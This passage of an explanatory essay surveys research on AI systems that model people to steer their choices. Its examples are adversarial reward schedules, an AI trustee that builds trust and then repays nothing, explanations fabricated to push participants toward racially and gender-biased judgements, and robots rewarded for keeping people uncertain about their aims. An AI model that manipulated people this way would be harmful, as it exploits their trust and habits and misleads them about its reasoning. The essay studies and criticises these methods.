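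The same method worked on two quite different tasks. In one, people pressed the space bar when a common "go" shape appeared and held back when a rare "no-go" shape did. There were 350 trials, and one in ten was a no-go. The adversary controlled only when the no-go trials came, not how many there were. It set their timing without seeing the person's responses, so it could use only what it had learned about people in general.

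Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order and tested the adversary on 139 others. Those 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, nearly a quarter more than the 9.5 made with a random order. Both averages exclude anyone with 32 errors or more. People make mistakes more often late in the task, and the adversary moved no-go trials towards the end. It did not put them all there, presumably because a cluster of them would have made people more alert. The program needed little enough computing power to run in the participant's web browser.

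The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and may send any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee returns as much of the tripled amount as he likes. If the investor sends all 20, the trustee receives 60, and if he returns half, the investor finishes the round with 30 instead of 20. The investor profits from sending units as long as the trustee returns more than a third of what he receives.

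People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. In the records used for training, 232 people had played with random repayments, and they generally invested more after a round in which they had got more back. That is a sensible heuristic for deciding whom to trust, and it is also what a swindler relies on. The adversary's score for each round was

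3 × investment − repayment

With 209 new people, the AI trustee repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the tenth and last round. If someone opened with a very small investment, it might return 75 percent to encourage a bigger one. It earned significantly more than the random trustee had. People lost whatever they invested in the last round, which is the study's clearest case of a loss. A selfish human trustee would have no reason to repay in that round either, and some investors may have expected this.

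Dezfouli and colleagues then trained another adversary on the same learner model, changing only how it was scored. The new adversary scored nothing until the end of the game, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals. In games with 155 people, it left a smaller gap than either the selfish adversary or the random trustee. When an investor sent 10 units, it returned about 30 percent, so each player finished the round with about 20.

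The fair adversary had to steer investors too. An investor who sends *x* units keeps 20 − *x*, and the trustee holds 3*x*. If *x* is below 5, the investor has more than the trustee before any repayment, so no repayment can make the split equal. The fair adversary therefore also made large repayments early on to draw out bigger investments. Both versions used what the model had learned about people's trust, and only the scoring rule led one to exploit investors and the other to treat them fairly.

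### When the model is of somebody else

All this depends on having a good model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues showed how much this matters when they also trained an adversary for the two-square task against a Q-learner, an artificial player that keeps a value for each square in a table like the one described for the rat. Steering a Q-learner takes a different strategy. A few rewards on the target during the first half of the session were enough to keep it choosing that square, because it had found no rewards on the other one. The adversary saved most of the target's rewards for the end, when it had to use up the other square's rewards and needed to offset their effect.

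The researchers then swapped the opponents, and the table gives the target share in each pairing. All four figures come from simulations in which learner models stood in for both the people and the Q-learners.

| Adversary trained against | Target share against a model of Q-learners | Target share against a model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

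A system that uses the wrong model loses most of its advantage over 50 percent. This is somewhat reassuring for people whose habits differ from the average, although even a small advantage can be profitable.

The table also helps to explain a gap in the main result. The adversary reached 76.4 percent against the model of people but 70 percent against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from the earlier ones. They also describe a more general problem called *extrapolation error*. The learner model had seen only ordinary play, and an adversary creates situations that are rare in ordinary play, such as a long run of rewards on one side followed by a stretch with none. The model's predictions in these situations are partly guesswork. Training may even steer the adversary toward the model's mistakes, because the adversary earns a point in simulation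 whenever the model predicts a click on the target, even if a real person would not click there.

Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this. For designing experiments, they also propose recording how people respond to the adversary, refitting the learner model and training the adversary again. They conjecture that repeating this process will often settle on the behaviour the experimenter wants. A laboratory has to recruit new volunteers for every cycle, whereas a company with a popular app gets new records every day.

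### Rewards in a regular pattern

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the two-square task and announced a competition to see who could steer people best. The competition was meant to compare "choice architects", who work from psychological rules of thumb, with "choice engineers", who optimise against a mathematical model of the chooser. An architect might reason that first impressions count, and so put all the target square's rewards at the beginning and all the other square's at the end. An engineer would search for the reward schedule that works best on the model.

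Their own simulations suggested that an engineer with the wrong model of the chooser could do worse than an architect with a rule of thumb. Against a Q-learner, the architect's simple schedule produced a target share of 55 percent. A schedule optimised for Q-learners produced 64 percent, but one optimised for a different model of choice produced only 53 percent. The competition would test whether any model of people was good enough to outperform the rule of thumb.

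It had two tracks. Entrants in the *static* track submitted a fixed list of which trials would have a reward on each square, and every participant got the same list. The rule of 25 rewards on each square allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such lists. Entrants in the *dynamic* track submitted a program that could use the participant's choices so far to place the next rewards. Such a program can also just follow a fixed list, so the best possible dynamic entry is at least as good as the best static one.

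The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk, each of whom made 100 choices under one schedule. They assigned more participants to the schedules that were doing well. The highest target share went to RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", a dynamic program by two doctoral students. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that it averaged 69.8 percent over 262 participants. Its two slightly different versions scored 70.4 and 69.2 percent.

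RaCaS contains no fitted model of anybody. *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by one of its designers, traces the idea to colleagues who tried out earlier schedules in the laboratory and kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The designers wondered whether the feeling of having understood the pattern was attractive in itself. They therefore gave the target a pattern that people could find:

| Choices | The target pays on |
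|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second click |
| 12–25 | every third click |
| 26–40 | every fourth click |
| 41–60 | every fifth click |
| 61–80 | every fourth click |
| 81–100 | every third click |

Someone who keeps clicking the target soon notices that every second click is rewarded. Then the rule changes, and after a few clicks there is a new one to discover. If she tries the other square, the pattern stops and restarts only when she has committed to the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw her back to the target.

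The rewards for the other square mostly appeared on the same trials as the target's. A participant who had worked out that the target was about to give a reward would click it and miss the reward on the other side. This is the same burning trick that the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues found by trial and error, but the designers of RaCaS reached it by introspection. Any remaining rewards for the other square came in the last few trials, when few participants were clicking it.

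This pattern reinforced itself. The less often people tried the other square, the more easily the program could hide rewards from them there, and the fewer they found when they did try it. They learned to expect few rewards from that square, and this was accurate for their own clicks.

Participants under RaCaS earned about 25.4 cents in rewards, statistically indistinguishable from the 25 cents they would have earned by tossing a coin. People under the other schedules averaged roughly three to five cents more. Within the RaCaS group, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. So people who were trying to make money, and thought they had worked out how, did no better than chance. They lost only a few cents, but that is not a trivial share of what was on offer.

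### Did the pattern beat the models?

The competition's organisers concluded instead that choice engineering was the most successful approach (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*). Hebrew University's press release, *Beyond intuition* (2025), credits the best schedule to a model called CATIE and does not mention RaCaS.

Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev introduced the CATIE model (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017). It treats a person as a mixture of four tendencies: repeating the last choice, following a recent trend in the payoffs, trying something at random, and picking whatever had the best payoffs on earlier occasions that followed the same run of outcomes. An engineer can test thousands of payoff schedules on the model and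 keep the one that shifts its choices the most.

The two papers can both be right about who won if they describe different tracks, which seems to be most of the explanation. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared each version of RaCaS with the best static schedule and found advantages of 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points, which puts the best static schedule between 62 and 67 percent. If that schedule was the CATIE one, as the organisers' praise for it implies, CATIE's target share was in the mid-sixties. RaCaS had the advantage of responding to each participant's choices. A static schedule, whatever theory it is based on, cannot stop giving rewards when someone strays from the target, or wait until she is committed to it before using up a reward on the other option.

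There is a smaller conflict over the static track results. According to Hebrew University, the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition alone. *Behind RaCaS* says its designers also entered static schedules built from rules of thumb, the best of which reached about 64 percent, not significantly different from the winner. Perhaps CATIE beat the intuitive schedules as a group without clearly beating the best of them. That would still somewhat favour the engineers, because a reliable method is more useful than one that depends on the right person having a hunch.

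RaCaS also does not show that hunches beat models when both can observe the player's choices. The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which used a learner model, reached 70 percent on the same task under the same rule of 25 rewards. That experiment was separate and had different participants, so the match with 69.8 percent may be partly luck. Still, it gives little reason to think that either method works better in the dynamic version.

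There is still disagreement about why people were drawn to the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that regularity attracts people even when it brings no extra money, and that models based solely on learning from reward are therefore incomplete. But as far as any participant could tell, the target did bring more money per click, because RaCaS hid the rewards on the other side. A simple reward learner would also have drifted towards it. Separating these explanations would require a condition with the same number of rewards at the same rate but in an irregular order, which the competition did not include. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people liked the predictability, the sense of control or something else. CATIE lies partway between the two explanations, because a chooser who considers what usually follows a given run of outcomes is already looking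 for patterns.

For the person being steered, the dispute matters less than the fact that both methods worked. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because they chose many details of the pattern arbitrarily and could tune them. They present it partly as a response to recent doubts about whether nudges have much effect. But their participants made 100 choices in one sitting, with no other information to guide them. The average preference grew for most of the session, but nobody checked whether it would last until the next day or persist after a friend mentioned that the other square was giving rewards.

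### Altering the reasons that people read

Few systems can control every reward, but many more can control what they tell people about a decision. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) applies the same approach to the explanations that come with an AI's advice.

Their participants used an AI's help in different tasks to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. The AI gave a recommendation and an explanation, which consisted of a score for each feature of the case. For a defendant, age might count towards a prediction of reoffending and the type of charge against it. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, produce such scores by estimating how much each feature contributed to the AI's output.

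Li and Yin first recorded how people used this advice. Between 42 and 80 people per task made 15 decisions each, so the smallest set of records held only 630 decisions. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right between 65 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the task. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to assume that people always follow the AI, but it was enough for the next step.

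The procedure looks for the explanation that makes the desired decision as likely as possible according to this network, provided that the explanation still supports what the AI recommended. In symbols, it chooses the scores *e′* to

minimise loss(*H*(*x*, *y*, *e′*), *t*), subject to sign(*e′*₁ + *e′*₂ + … + *e′*ₙ) = sign(*y*)

Here *x* is the case, *y* is the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1), *H* is the network that predicts the person's decision, and *t* is the decision the manipulator wants. The loss is small when *H* gives *t* a high probability. The condition on the right requires the sum of the scores to have the same sign as the recommendation, so that a prediction that the defendant will reoffend never appears beside an explanation that, on balance, suggests the opposite.

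The search starts from random scores and adjusts them step by step. It needs no access to the AI whose advice it is supposed to explain. The finished explanation is therefore fitted entirely to the reader. It reflects which way the AI's recommendation went but contains no information about how the AI arrived at that recommendation.

In one experiment, Li and Yin acted as a manipulator who wanted biased decisions: "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not" for every white one, high incomes for men and low ones for women, and similar divisions in the text tasks. Participants saw the same AI recommendations whether or not the accompanying explanations were altered. Li and Yin measured fairness by the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. In the defendants' case, false positives were people whom participants wrongly expected to reoffend, and false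 negatives were people who reoffended when participants expected them not to.

The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives in the tasks about incomes and defendants. The evidence for a wider false-positive gap was weaker in the task about toxic texts (*p* < 0.1). In the bias task, the altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false negatives. No task showed a clear increase in both gaps.

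The loss from a misjudgment like those in this experiment would fall mainly on the defendant. The participant might miss a one-dollar bonus for accuracy, but a real defendant might stay in prison. The participant counts as exploited mostly because she presumably did not want to be unfair. An organisation that wanted discriminatory decisions could get some of them this way without changing the AI's recommendations and with a person approving each decision.

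Li and Yin also tried to help people make better decisions. They used a published method that combines a person's judgement with the AI's to set the desired decision. In their tests, the combination generally did better than either alone. The explanations now had to lead people to accept the AI's advice when it was probably right and reject it when it was probably wrong. Because the scores still had to favour the AI's advice overall, an explanation could discourage people from following bad advice only by supporting it unconvincingly. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. It did not rise for toxic texts, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

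This is accommodation, since the participants wanted to be accurate and became more so. It is still uncomfortable, because the explanation they read was made up. A participant who found out might reasonably ask why the system had not told her that its advice on this case was unreliable.

Participants rated the altered explanations much as others rated the ordinary ones, whether the aim was harmful or helpful. Li and Yin found no significant differences in how transparent, useful, understandable or satisfactory people thought the explanations were, in how well the explanations matched their own reasoning, or in their trust in the AI. They take this to mean that people generally fail to notice anything wrong, but the design supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so those shown altered ones had no genuine ones for comparison, and rating an explanation's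 usefulness is different from judging whether someone has tampered with it. However, someone using such a system at work would usually be in the same position, with only one explanation and no reason to ask whether it had been altered.

Studies that measure only reported trust may miss this kind of influence. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment on misleading explanations that measures an attack's success by how much trust people report in wrong answers. In Li and Yin's experiments, however, people's decisions changed while their reported trust did not.

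## AI partners that learn a team's conventions and change them

A warehouse robot or a self-driving car in traffic works beside people, so it takes part in their conventions and can change those conventions by how it behaves, whereas a system that controls rewards or explanations influences people from outside.

### Joining a team without rehearsal

Strangers playing football in a park have to work out who plays where during the match. Researchers call this kind of cooperation, without any prior agreement or joint training, *ad hoc teamwork*. In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues set the challenge of building an AI agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" (quoted in Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*).

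Mirsky and colleagues list three assumptions behind the problem. The agent cannot agree on roles or practise with its teammates before the task starts. It cannot rewrite their policies, though its actions may influence what they do. The agent and its teammates share an objective, but a teammate may also have other goals, such as a bonus for scoring, if these do not conflict with the shared one. The shared objective leaves little room for exploitation, but it is an assumption about the setting. The same algorithms will run just as well on a score that counts only the agent's gains.

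The usual solution has two steps. Researchers first train a varied population of artificial partners, often by letting each one play with a copy of itself until the two settle on a convention. They then train the agent to score as highly as possible, on average, with partners drawn at random from that population. The resulting policy is a best response to the population, which Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, write roughly as

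π* = arg max over π of E[ *J*(π, π′) ], with π′ drawn from *P*

Here *P* is the population, *J*(π, π′) is the expected total score when the agent's policy π plays with a partner π′, and E is the average over partners. "Arg max" selects the policy with the highest average.

The formula has no term for learning about the partner, but it rewards an agent for doing so. Suppose nine partners in ten keep right on a narrow road, one in ten keeps left, and a safe pass scores 1. Over 20 meetings with the same partner, an agent that always keeps right scores 18 on average. An agent that keeps right once and then copies its partner's last move averages 19.9. Training therefore favours the second policy if the agent can remember earlier moves.

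When there are several conventions and partners do not follow them perfectly, the agent can use Bayes' rule:

new belief in a convention = (old belief × probability of the partner's move under that convention) ÷ (sum of the same product over all conventions)

Suppose that a kitchen robot assigns equal probability to three conventions: the human cook fetches the ingredients, the two take turns, or the robot fetches them. The cook's chance of reaching for an onion at any given moment is 0.8 under the first convention, 0.3 under the second and 0.1 under the third. If she reaches for one, the probability the robot assigns to the first convention rises from 33 to 67 percent, and if she then reaches for another, it rises to 86 percent. Some systems carry out this calculation explicitly. Others, including those of Sriraman and colleagues, use a neural network with a memory, which learns to respond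 to the partner's moves without anyone programming the rule into it.

Two moves are enough only because the robot started with a short list of conventions. If the cook follows one that isn't on the list, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability among the three that are. The mix of conventions among an agent's training partners matters for a similar reason. Sriraman and colleagues built a matching game in which every convention earned the same score but some were much easier to find by trial and error. Most of the partners they trained settled on the easiest one. Giving each convention equal weight in the agent's training raised its score by up to 40 percent with test partners spread evenly across the conventions. Human teams probably aren't spread evenly, so equal weights are still a guess, though a better one than the mix that training happened to produce.

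### The rules of a task and the conventions of a pair

An agent that learns a task and a partner's conventions together may have to start again whenever either changes. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues tried to separate the two in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021). Following Lewis, they treat a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, whereas rules lead any sensible pair of partners to the same solution.

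Their simplest example is a game in which two players each pick one of four levers without talking, and score a point only if both pick the same good lever. When only one lever is good, the rules determine the choice. When two are good, the players need a convention, because they would match only half the time if each picked between the two at random.

Shih and colleagues gave their agent one network for the task, which it uses with everybody, and a separate small network for each partner. Each network assigns a probability to every action, and the agent multiplies them:

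probability of an action ∝ (task network's probability) × (partner network's probability)

The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose levers 2 and 4 are both good. The task network gives each a probability of 0.5, and one partner's network gives 0.9 to lever 2 and 0.1 to lever 4. The agent then picks lever 2 with probability 0.9. If lever 1 is the only good one, the task network gives it nearly all the probability, so the partner network hardly affects the choice.

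During training, an extra penalty pushes the task network towards the average of the agent's responses to all its partners. If every partner requires the same response, the average is concentrated on one action, which the agent treats as part of the task. The average is spread out when partners differ, and the partner networks then determine the action. The agent would mistake a convention for part of the task if every training partner happened to share it, just as an agent that had only driven in France would learn keeping right as a rule of driving.

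The researchers also checked whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They put 23 pairs of people in separate rooms and gave each pair five tries at three versions of the lever game. The players saw each other's choice after each try and could not communicate in any other way. They then moved straight on to a new set of levers. On their first try with the new set, pairs coordinated much better when the two good levers were the same as before than when they were a different pair. Presumably they had kept the convention they had just formed, although nobody had asked them to.

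An agent that learns how someone coordinates in one task may therefore be able to predict what they will do in another. For example, a worker used to letting a robot take the left-hand aisle may keep doing so after the company moves to a new warehouse. But Shih and colleagues tested their agent only with simulated partners, some of which they built from the records of the 23 pairs.

### From following to steering

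An agent that trains only with partners who never change their convention learns to follow theirs. It gains nothing by trying a better one, because none of those partners can switch to it. To learn to change a partner's convention, the agent needs experience with people or programs that respond to what it does.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took that experience from records of people playing together. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of records and doesn't try anything out during training. The game was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen, put onions or tomatoes into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. The records came from 20 ordinary games and 5 in which one player earned a little extra for moving ingredients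 to the counters, without the other player knowing.

The researchers then changed what the game rewarded. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it. To get the person to plate the soup, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter beside them and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve the soup. Hong and colleagues confirmed that nobody in the records had passed a plate like this.

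The agent could learn this because the records contained the pieces. In one game, a player might pick up a plate by mistake and leave it on the counter. In another, a player might find a plate nearby, pick it up and deliver a soup. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings plus the value of the situation it leads to:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action in the next situation

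The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. Having a plate near the partner has a high value in the second game, and the first game shows how to get one there. The formula combines the two, so putting down the plate also gets a high value. The training method lowers the value of actions that rarely appear in the records, because an agent that hasn't tried them can easily overestimate their value.

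Ten people played with the trained agents, with 30 games for each combination of kitchen and agent type. The offline learner scored higher on average than an agent that imitated all the human games, one that imitated only the ten best, and one trained with a population of artificial partners. The last of these was trained by the standard method, so learning from people's actual mistakes seems to have been more useful here than practising with competent programs.

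In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes counted double, and players could block each other's way. Here the agent needed to anticipate its partner's moves, so the researchers gave it an estimate of the partner's *latent strategy*, the unobserved plan or habit behind the partner's actions. One network compressed the last four situations into eight numbers that helped to predict the partner's next move, and the agent used those numbers when choosing its own. In one game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, and then went back to work.

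With the same ten people, this agent scored higher than one given the same recent history without the eight numbers. When the partner was a program that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same. This is good evidence that the agent's advantage came from changing what people did, since it was no better at cooking by itself. Hong and colleagues also point out that pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. That is weaker evidence, because no soup is ready at the start of a game, so any pair would probably earn less in the first 100 steps.

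Blocking someone's way is less polite than handing them a plate, but both raised the two players' shared score. The researchers warn that such influence can do harm if the agent has the wrong objective, and they give recommender systems as an example. A shared score can also be the wrong objective. If a warehouse scores a robot and a worker together on parcels per hour, the robot may learn to hand her parcels so fast that she hurts her back.

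Sriraman and colleagues taught an agent to steer by changing its practice partners, using three levels of player:

- *Level 0* players each follow one fixed convention, which they learned by playing with a copy of themselves.
- *Level 1* players can adapt, but only among some of the conventions. Each trains with level 0 players from at least two conventions, and never from all of them.
- The *level 2* agent trains with players from both lower levels. It has to find out which kind of partner it has and, if the partner can adapt, which conventions are within its reach.

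The method first finds the conventions. It has every pair of level 0 players play together, records the scores in a grid, and groups players whose scores are high and low with the same partners.

In one test game, two players each choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds. They score only when their choices match, and some matches are worth more points than others. Suppose a partner's current convention scores 4 points a round and a better one would score 8. An agent that follows the current convention from the start scores 80. An agent that tries the better action for the first four rounds scores nothing in those rounds. Over the other 16 rounds, it scores 128 if the partner switches, or 64 if the partner cannot switch and the agent returns to the old convention. Trying the better action gives a higher expected score if the chance that the partner can switch is above one in four.

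The level 2 agent learned to probe in this way. With partners fixed on the least valuable convention, it took three to six rounds to adopt that convention, while most of the other methods did so within three. When conventions differed in value, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10 to 50 percent with adaptable partners and losses of up to 5 percent with fixed ones, though some individual results fall outside those ranges. In a manufacturing game where some production routes were better than others, the agent scored at most 74 out of 100 with fixed partners, while the best alternative scored 81. In the same game, agents trained to follow their partner's lead often did very badly with adaptable partners, because the agent and its partner each waited for the other to commit.

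Every partner in these tests was a program, not a person. A person might take four rounds of deliberate mistakes, made as probes, for incompetence and stop cooperating, or might give way sooner than the programs did.

In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) recorded 225 games of *Overcooked* played by 15 people and found that their play often differed substantially from what a planning program would do. The researchers wanted to infer what a partner is *able* to do, so that an agent could use the knowledge in later tasks. A person who never carries heavy boxes, for example, may have a bad back or may have found something more useful to do. An agent that can't tell which is true may keep trying to steer someone into a job they cannot do. The researchers' program simulates the game under different assumptions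 about a person's abilities and keeps the assumptions that best match what the person did. Its estimates improved considerably when it compared each person's game with a range of plausible plans instead of one ideal plan.

### Who gives way

All the games so far gave both players the same score. Now suppose that a delivery robot and a person, whose interests differ, keep meeting at a doorway too narrow for both. Whoever goes first gets 3 and the other gets 1, but if both push forward, they clash and each gets 0. The person goes first if the robot hangs back, and yields with probability *q* if the robot pushes forward.

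Pushing forward earns the robot 3*q* on average, and hanging back earns it 1. A robot that maximizes only its own score therefore pushes forward whenever *q* is above 1/3. The table shows the average result per meeting.

| What the robot does | Robot | Person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hangs back | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Takes turns, with no clashes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Insists, *q* = 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
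| Insists, *q* = 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Insists, *q* = 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

A person who yields nine times in ten gets 0.9 with a robot that insists and would get 2 with one that took turns. She may be yielding out of a habit of politeness that works well with other people, who are polite in return. If she has not noticed that the robot relies on this habit, the case fits the definition of exploitation used here. The person can also lose far more than the robot gains. At *q* = 0.4, the robot gains 0.2 by insisting instead of hanging back, and the person loses 2.6.

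If the robot's score is instead the total for both of them, insisting brings 4*q* and hanging back brings 4, so the robot has no reason to risk a clash. If it can predict when the person is about to hold back, it can go first at those moments and let her go first at others, so that they take turns without having to discuss it. This accommodation takes the same skill at predicting her as the exploitation did. The trust-game adversaries of Dezfouli and colleagues likewise used the same model of people with two different scoring rules.

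However, rewarding the robot for the total score does not guarantee a fair split. If the person always yields, the robot can go first every time and the total will still be 4, but she will get only 1. A designer who wants the robot to take turns with her has to reward an even split as well as a high total.

The person can also resist by refusing to yield. Suppose that the robot estimates *q* from her last ten responses, and she yielded in all ten. If she then refuses seven times in a row, the estimate drops to 0.3 and the robot starts to hang back. She loses 7 points by refusing, since she gets 0 each time instead of 1. After that she gets 3 per meeting instead of 1, so she is ahead after four more meetings. But if the robot uses a single estimate for everyone in the city, she loses just as many points and has almost no effect on the estimate unless many other people refuse too.

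### When people stop giving way

People learn to resist an aggressive machine, at least in a driving game. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) define a robot's behaviour as influential if its expected reward is higher than under its original policy and the person acts differently than they otherwise would have. The definition applies whether the person gains or loses, so it covers both accommodation and exploitation.

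In their first study, people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions. The car earned its reward by slowing them down:

car's reward = −(person's speed) − 10 if there is a collision

The researchers present this as a way to make aggressive drivers safer, but in the game it set the car's goal almost directly against the person's. The car chose its moves by predicting how a driver who wanted points would respond, and it treated each meeting as the first.

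Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 times in each setting. The 45 online participants watched the start of each meeting and chose whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often by the end than at the beginning. The 10 people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals also made significantly more progress in their last meetings than in their first. They had practised on empty roads beforehand until they consistently reached expert scores, so it is less likely that they had merely become better drivers.

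At the roundabout, the online participants rarely yielded even at the start, and the change was not significant. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that people thought they had the right of way. If so, an existing convention limited the car's influence on their behavior.

Practice helped the drivers because they could see the car cut in front of them and how much it slowed them down. Practice would have helped people in the two-square task less, because they never saw the rewards they missed.

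Sagheb and colleagues argue that influence fades because the robot's model of people is fixed. Some earlier methods do let a person change strategy, for example from aggressive to defensive driving, but they assume that the person always reacts to the robot by the same rule. The new framework lets the rule change too:

next strategy = *g*₁(situation, both actions, current strategy, current rule)

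next rule = *g*₂(situation, both actions, current rule)

A driver's rule may at first be to brake when the robot car cuts in, but after the tenth time it may be to speed up before the car can. The car cannot observe the driver's strategy or rule, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, updates these probabilities from what the driver does, and accounts for later encounters when it plans.

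The doorway shows how much this can matter. Suppose that *q* starts at 0.9, falls by 0.05 each time the robot insists and rises by 0.05 each time it hangs back, up to a limit of 0.9. A robot that looks only at the current meeting insists for 12 meetings, by which time *q* is down to 0.3. From then on, it earns about 1 per meeting. Over 30 meetings it collects about 41 points. A robot that insists and hangs back alternately collects 55.5, and the person gets 58.5 instead of about 38. So a selfish robot that looks far enough ahead may treat people better, as long as they get fed up at this sort of rate. (It would still do well to insist in the last few meetings, much as the AI trustee repaid nothing in its last round.)

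In their experiments, however, the researchers' robots kept their influence at least partly by becoming hard to predict. In one, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person had 25 meetings with a drone using the old method and 25 with one using a simplified version of the new framework. The old drone always backed off when someone came within a certain distance. The new one had an extra term in its reward:

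λ × (the person's uncertainty about what the drone is trying to do)

Here λ sets how much this uncertainty counts. In practice, the drone switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when someone was very close. It spent significantly less time in reverse than the old drone, so people were letting it go first more often. Perhaps they could not work out its aims, as the researchers intended, or they may have been wary of a flying machine that behaved erratically.

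A robot rewarded for keeping people uncertain, like the drone, has a direct incentive to stop them learning how it influences them. Exploitation requires much the same lack of awareness. Telling people that the drone sometimes bluffs would help them less than telling them the exact distance at which the old drone always backed off.

The last study used the full framework in the driving game. Twenty people each met the car 180 times, 30 times for each combination of two settings and three control methods. All three methods slowed people down at first. By the end, participants had found ways around the old method and a version of it that added random noise to the car's movements. The new method still slowed them on the highway and got the car across the intersection first. Participants rated it harder to predict than the other two and said they changed their own driving more because of it.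 Adding noise to a car's movements is apparently not enough to maintain its influence on drivers.

Some of the statistical tests treat each meeting as independent evidence, although all the meetings came from 11 people in one study and 20 in the other, so the results are less certain than their very small *p*-values suggest. Thirty meetings in one setting is also little experience compared with years of commuting, and participants could not ask other drivers how they handled the car.

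### Leading people to reveal their goals

A robot can also influence people to make them easier to predict. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would act differently. A robot that creates one learns more from the person's next move than it would by only watching.

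Suppose a cook is making either oatmeal or a parfait, and the robot considers them equally likely. Both recipes need oats, so if she fetches the oats, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's beliefs at 50 percent each. Only the oatmeal needs salt and only the parfait needs sugar, so fetching either one would reveal which dish she is making. The robot therefore does the jobs that both recipes share, such as fetching a spoon. This helps her whichever dish she is making, and it leaves her with the jobs that reveal her goal.

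In simulations with 30 recipes, the pair needed an average of 0.7 steps more than the 18.7 that a recipe required. A robot that chose actions mainly to gain information needed 7 extra steps, because it often fetched things that nobody wanted. A robot that only updated its beliefs from what it saw and helped with the most likely recipe needed 11 extra steps.

The researchers used the same idea in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, one of them standing in for a person. The hider follows a secret route, dodges whenever it sees the seeker, and then returns to its route. The seeker uses this automatic dodge to learn the route. It shows itself when the dodge will take the hider towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider turns. In a demonstration with real robots, it caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, compared with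 66 for a seeker that explored at random and 51 for one that only tried to get close.

Revealing a goal saved the cook work but made the hider lose the game. Outside the laboratory, a person may not know whether revealing a goal will help or hurt them. For example, a shopping assistant might ask a buyer whether she would rather have a cheaper phone or one that arrives tomorrow, and she chooses the one that arrives tomorrow. If the assistant works for her, her answer helps it find the right phone. If it works for the seller and can set her price, it can infer from the same answer that she is in a hurry and will probably pay more.

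These results come from simulated people and from demonstrations in which one of the researchers played the human. The method needs a list of every goal a person might have and the ways to pursue it, and it assumes that people make no mistakes and do not change their minds. The dodge that the seeker relied on was part of the hider's program. Nobody has yet tested whether ordinary players react consistently enough for a robot to use their reactions in the same way.

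## Goodbyes, politeness and the assumption of good faith in conversation

People answer when someone asks them a question, and most would not leave a conversation without saying goodbye. These manners work well between people. A chatbot can exploit them only if people also follow them with machines.

### Manners towards machines

People usually rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks them than when someone else does. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people extend the same courtesy to computers. A computer presented students with facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as Heyselaar (2023) recounts in *The CASA theory no longer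 applies to desktop computers*.

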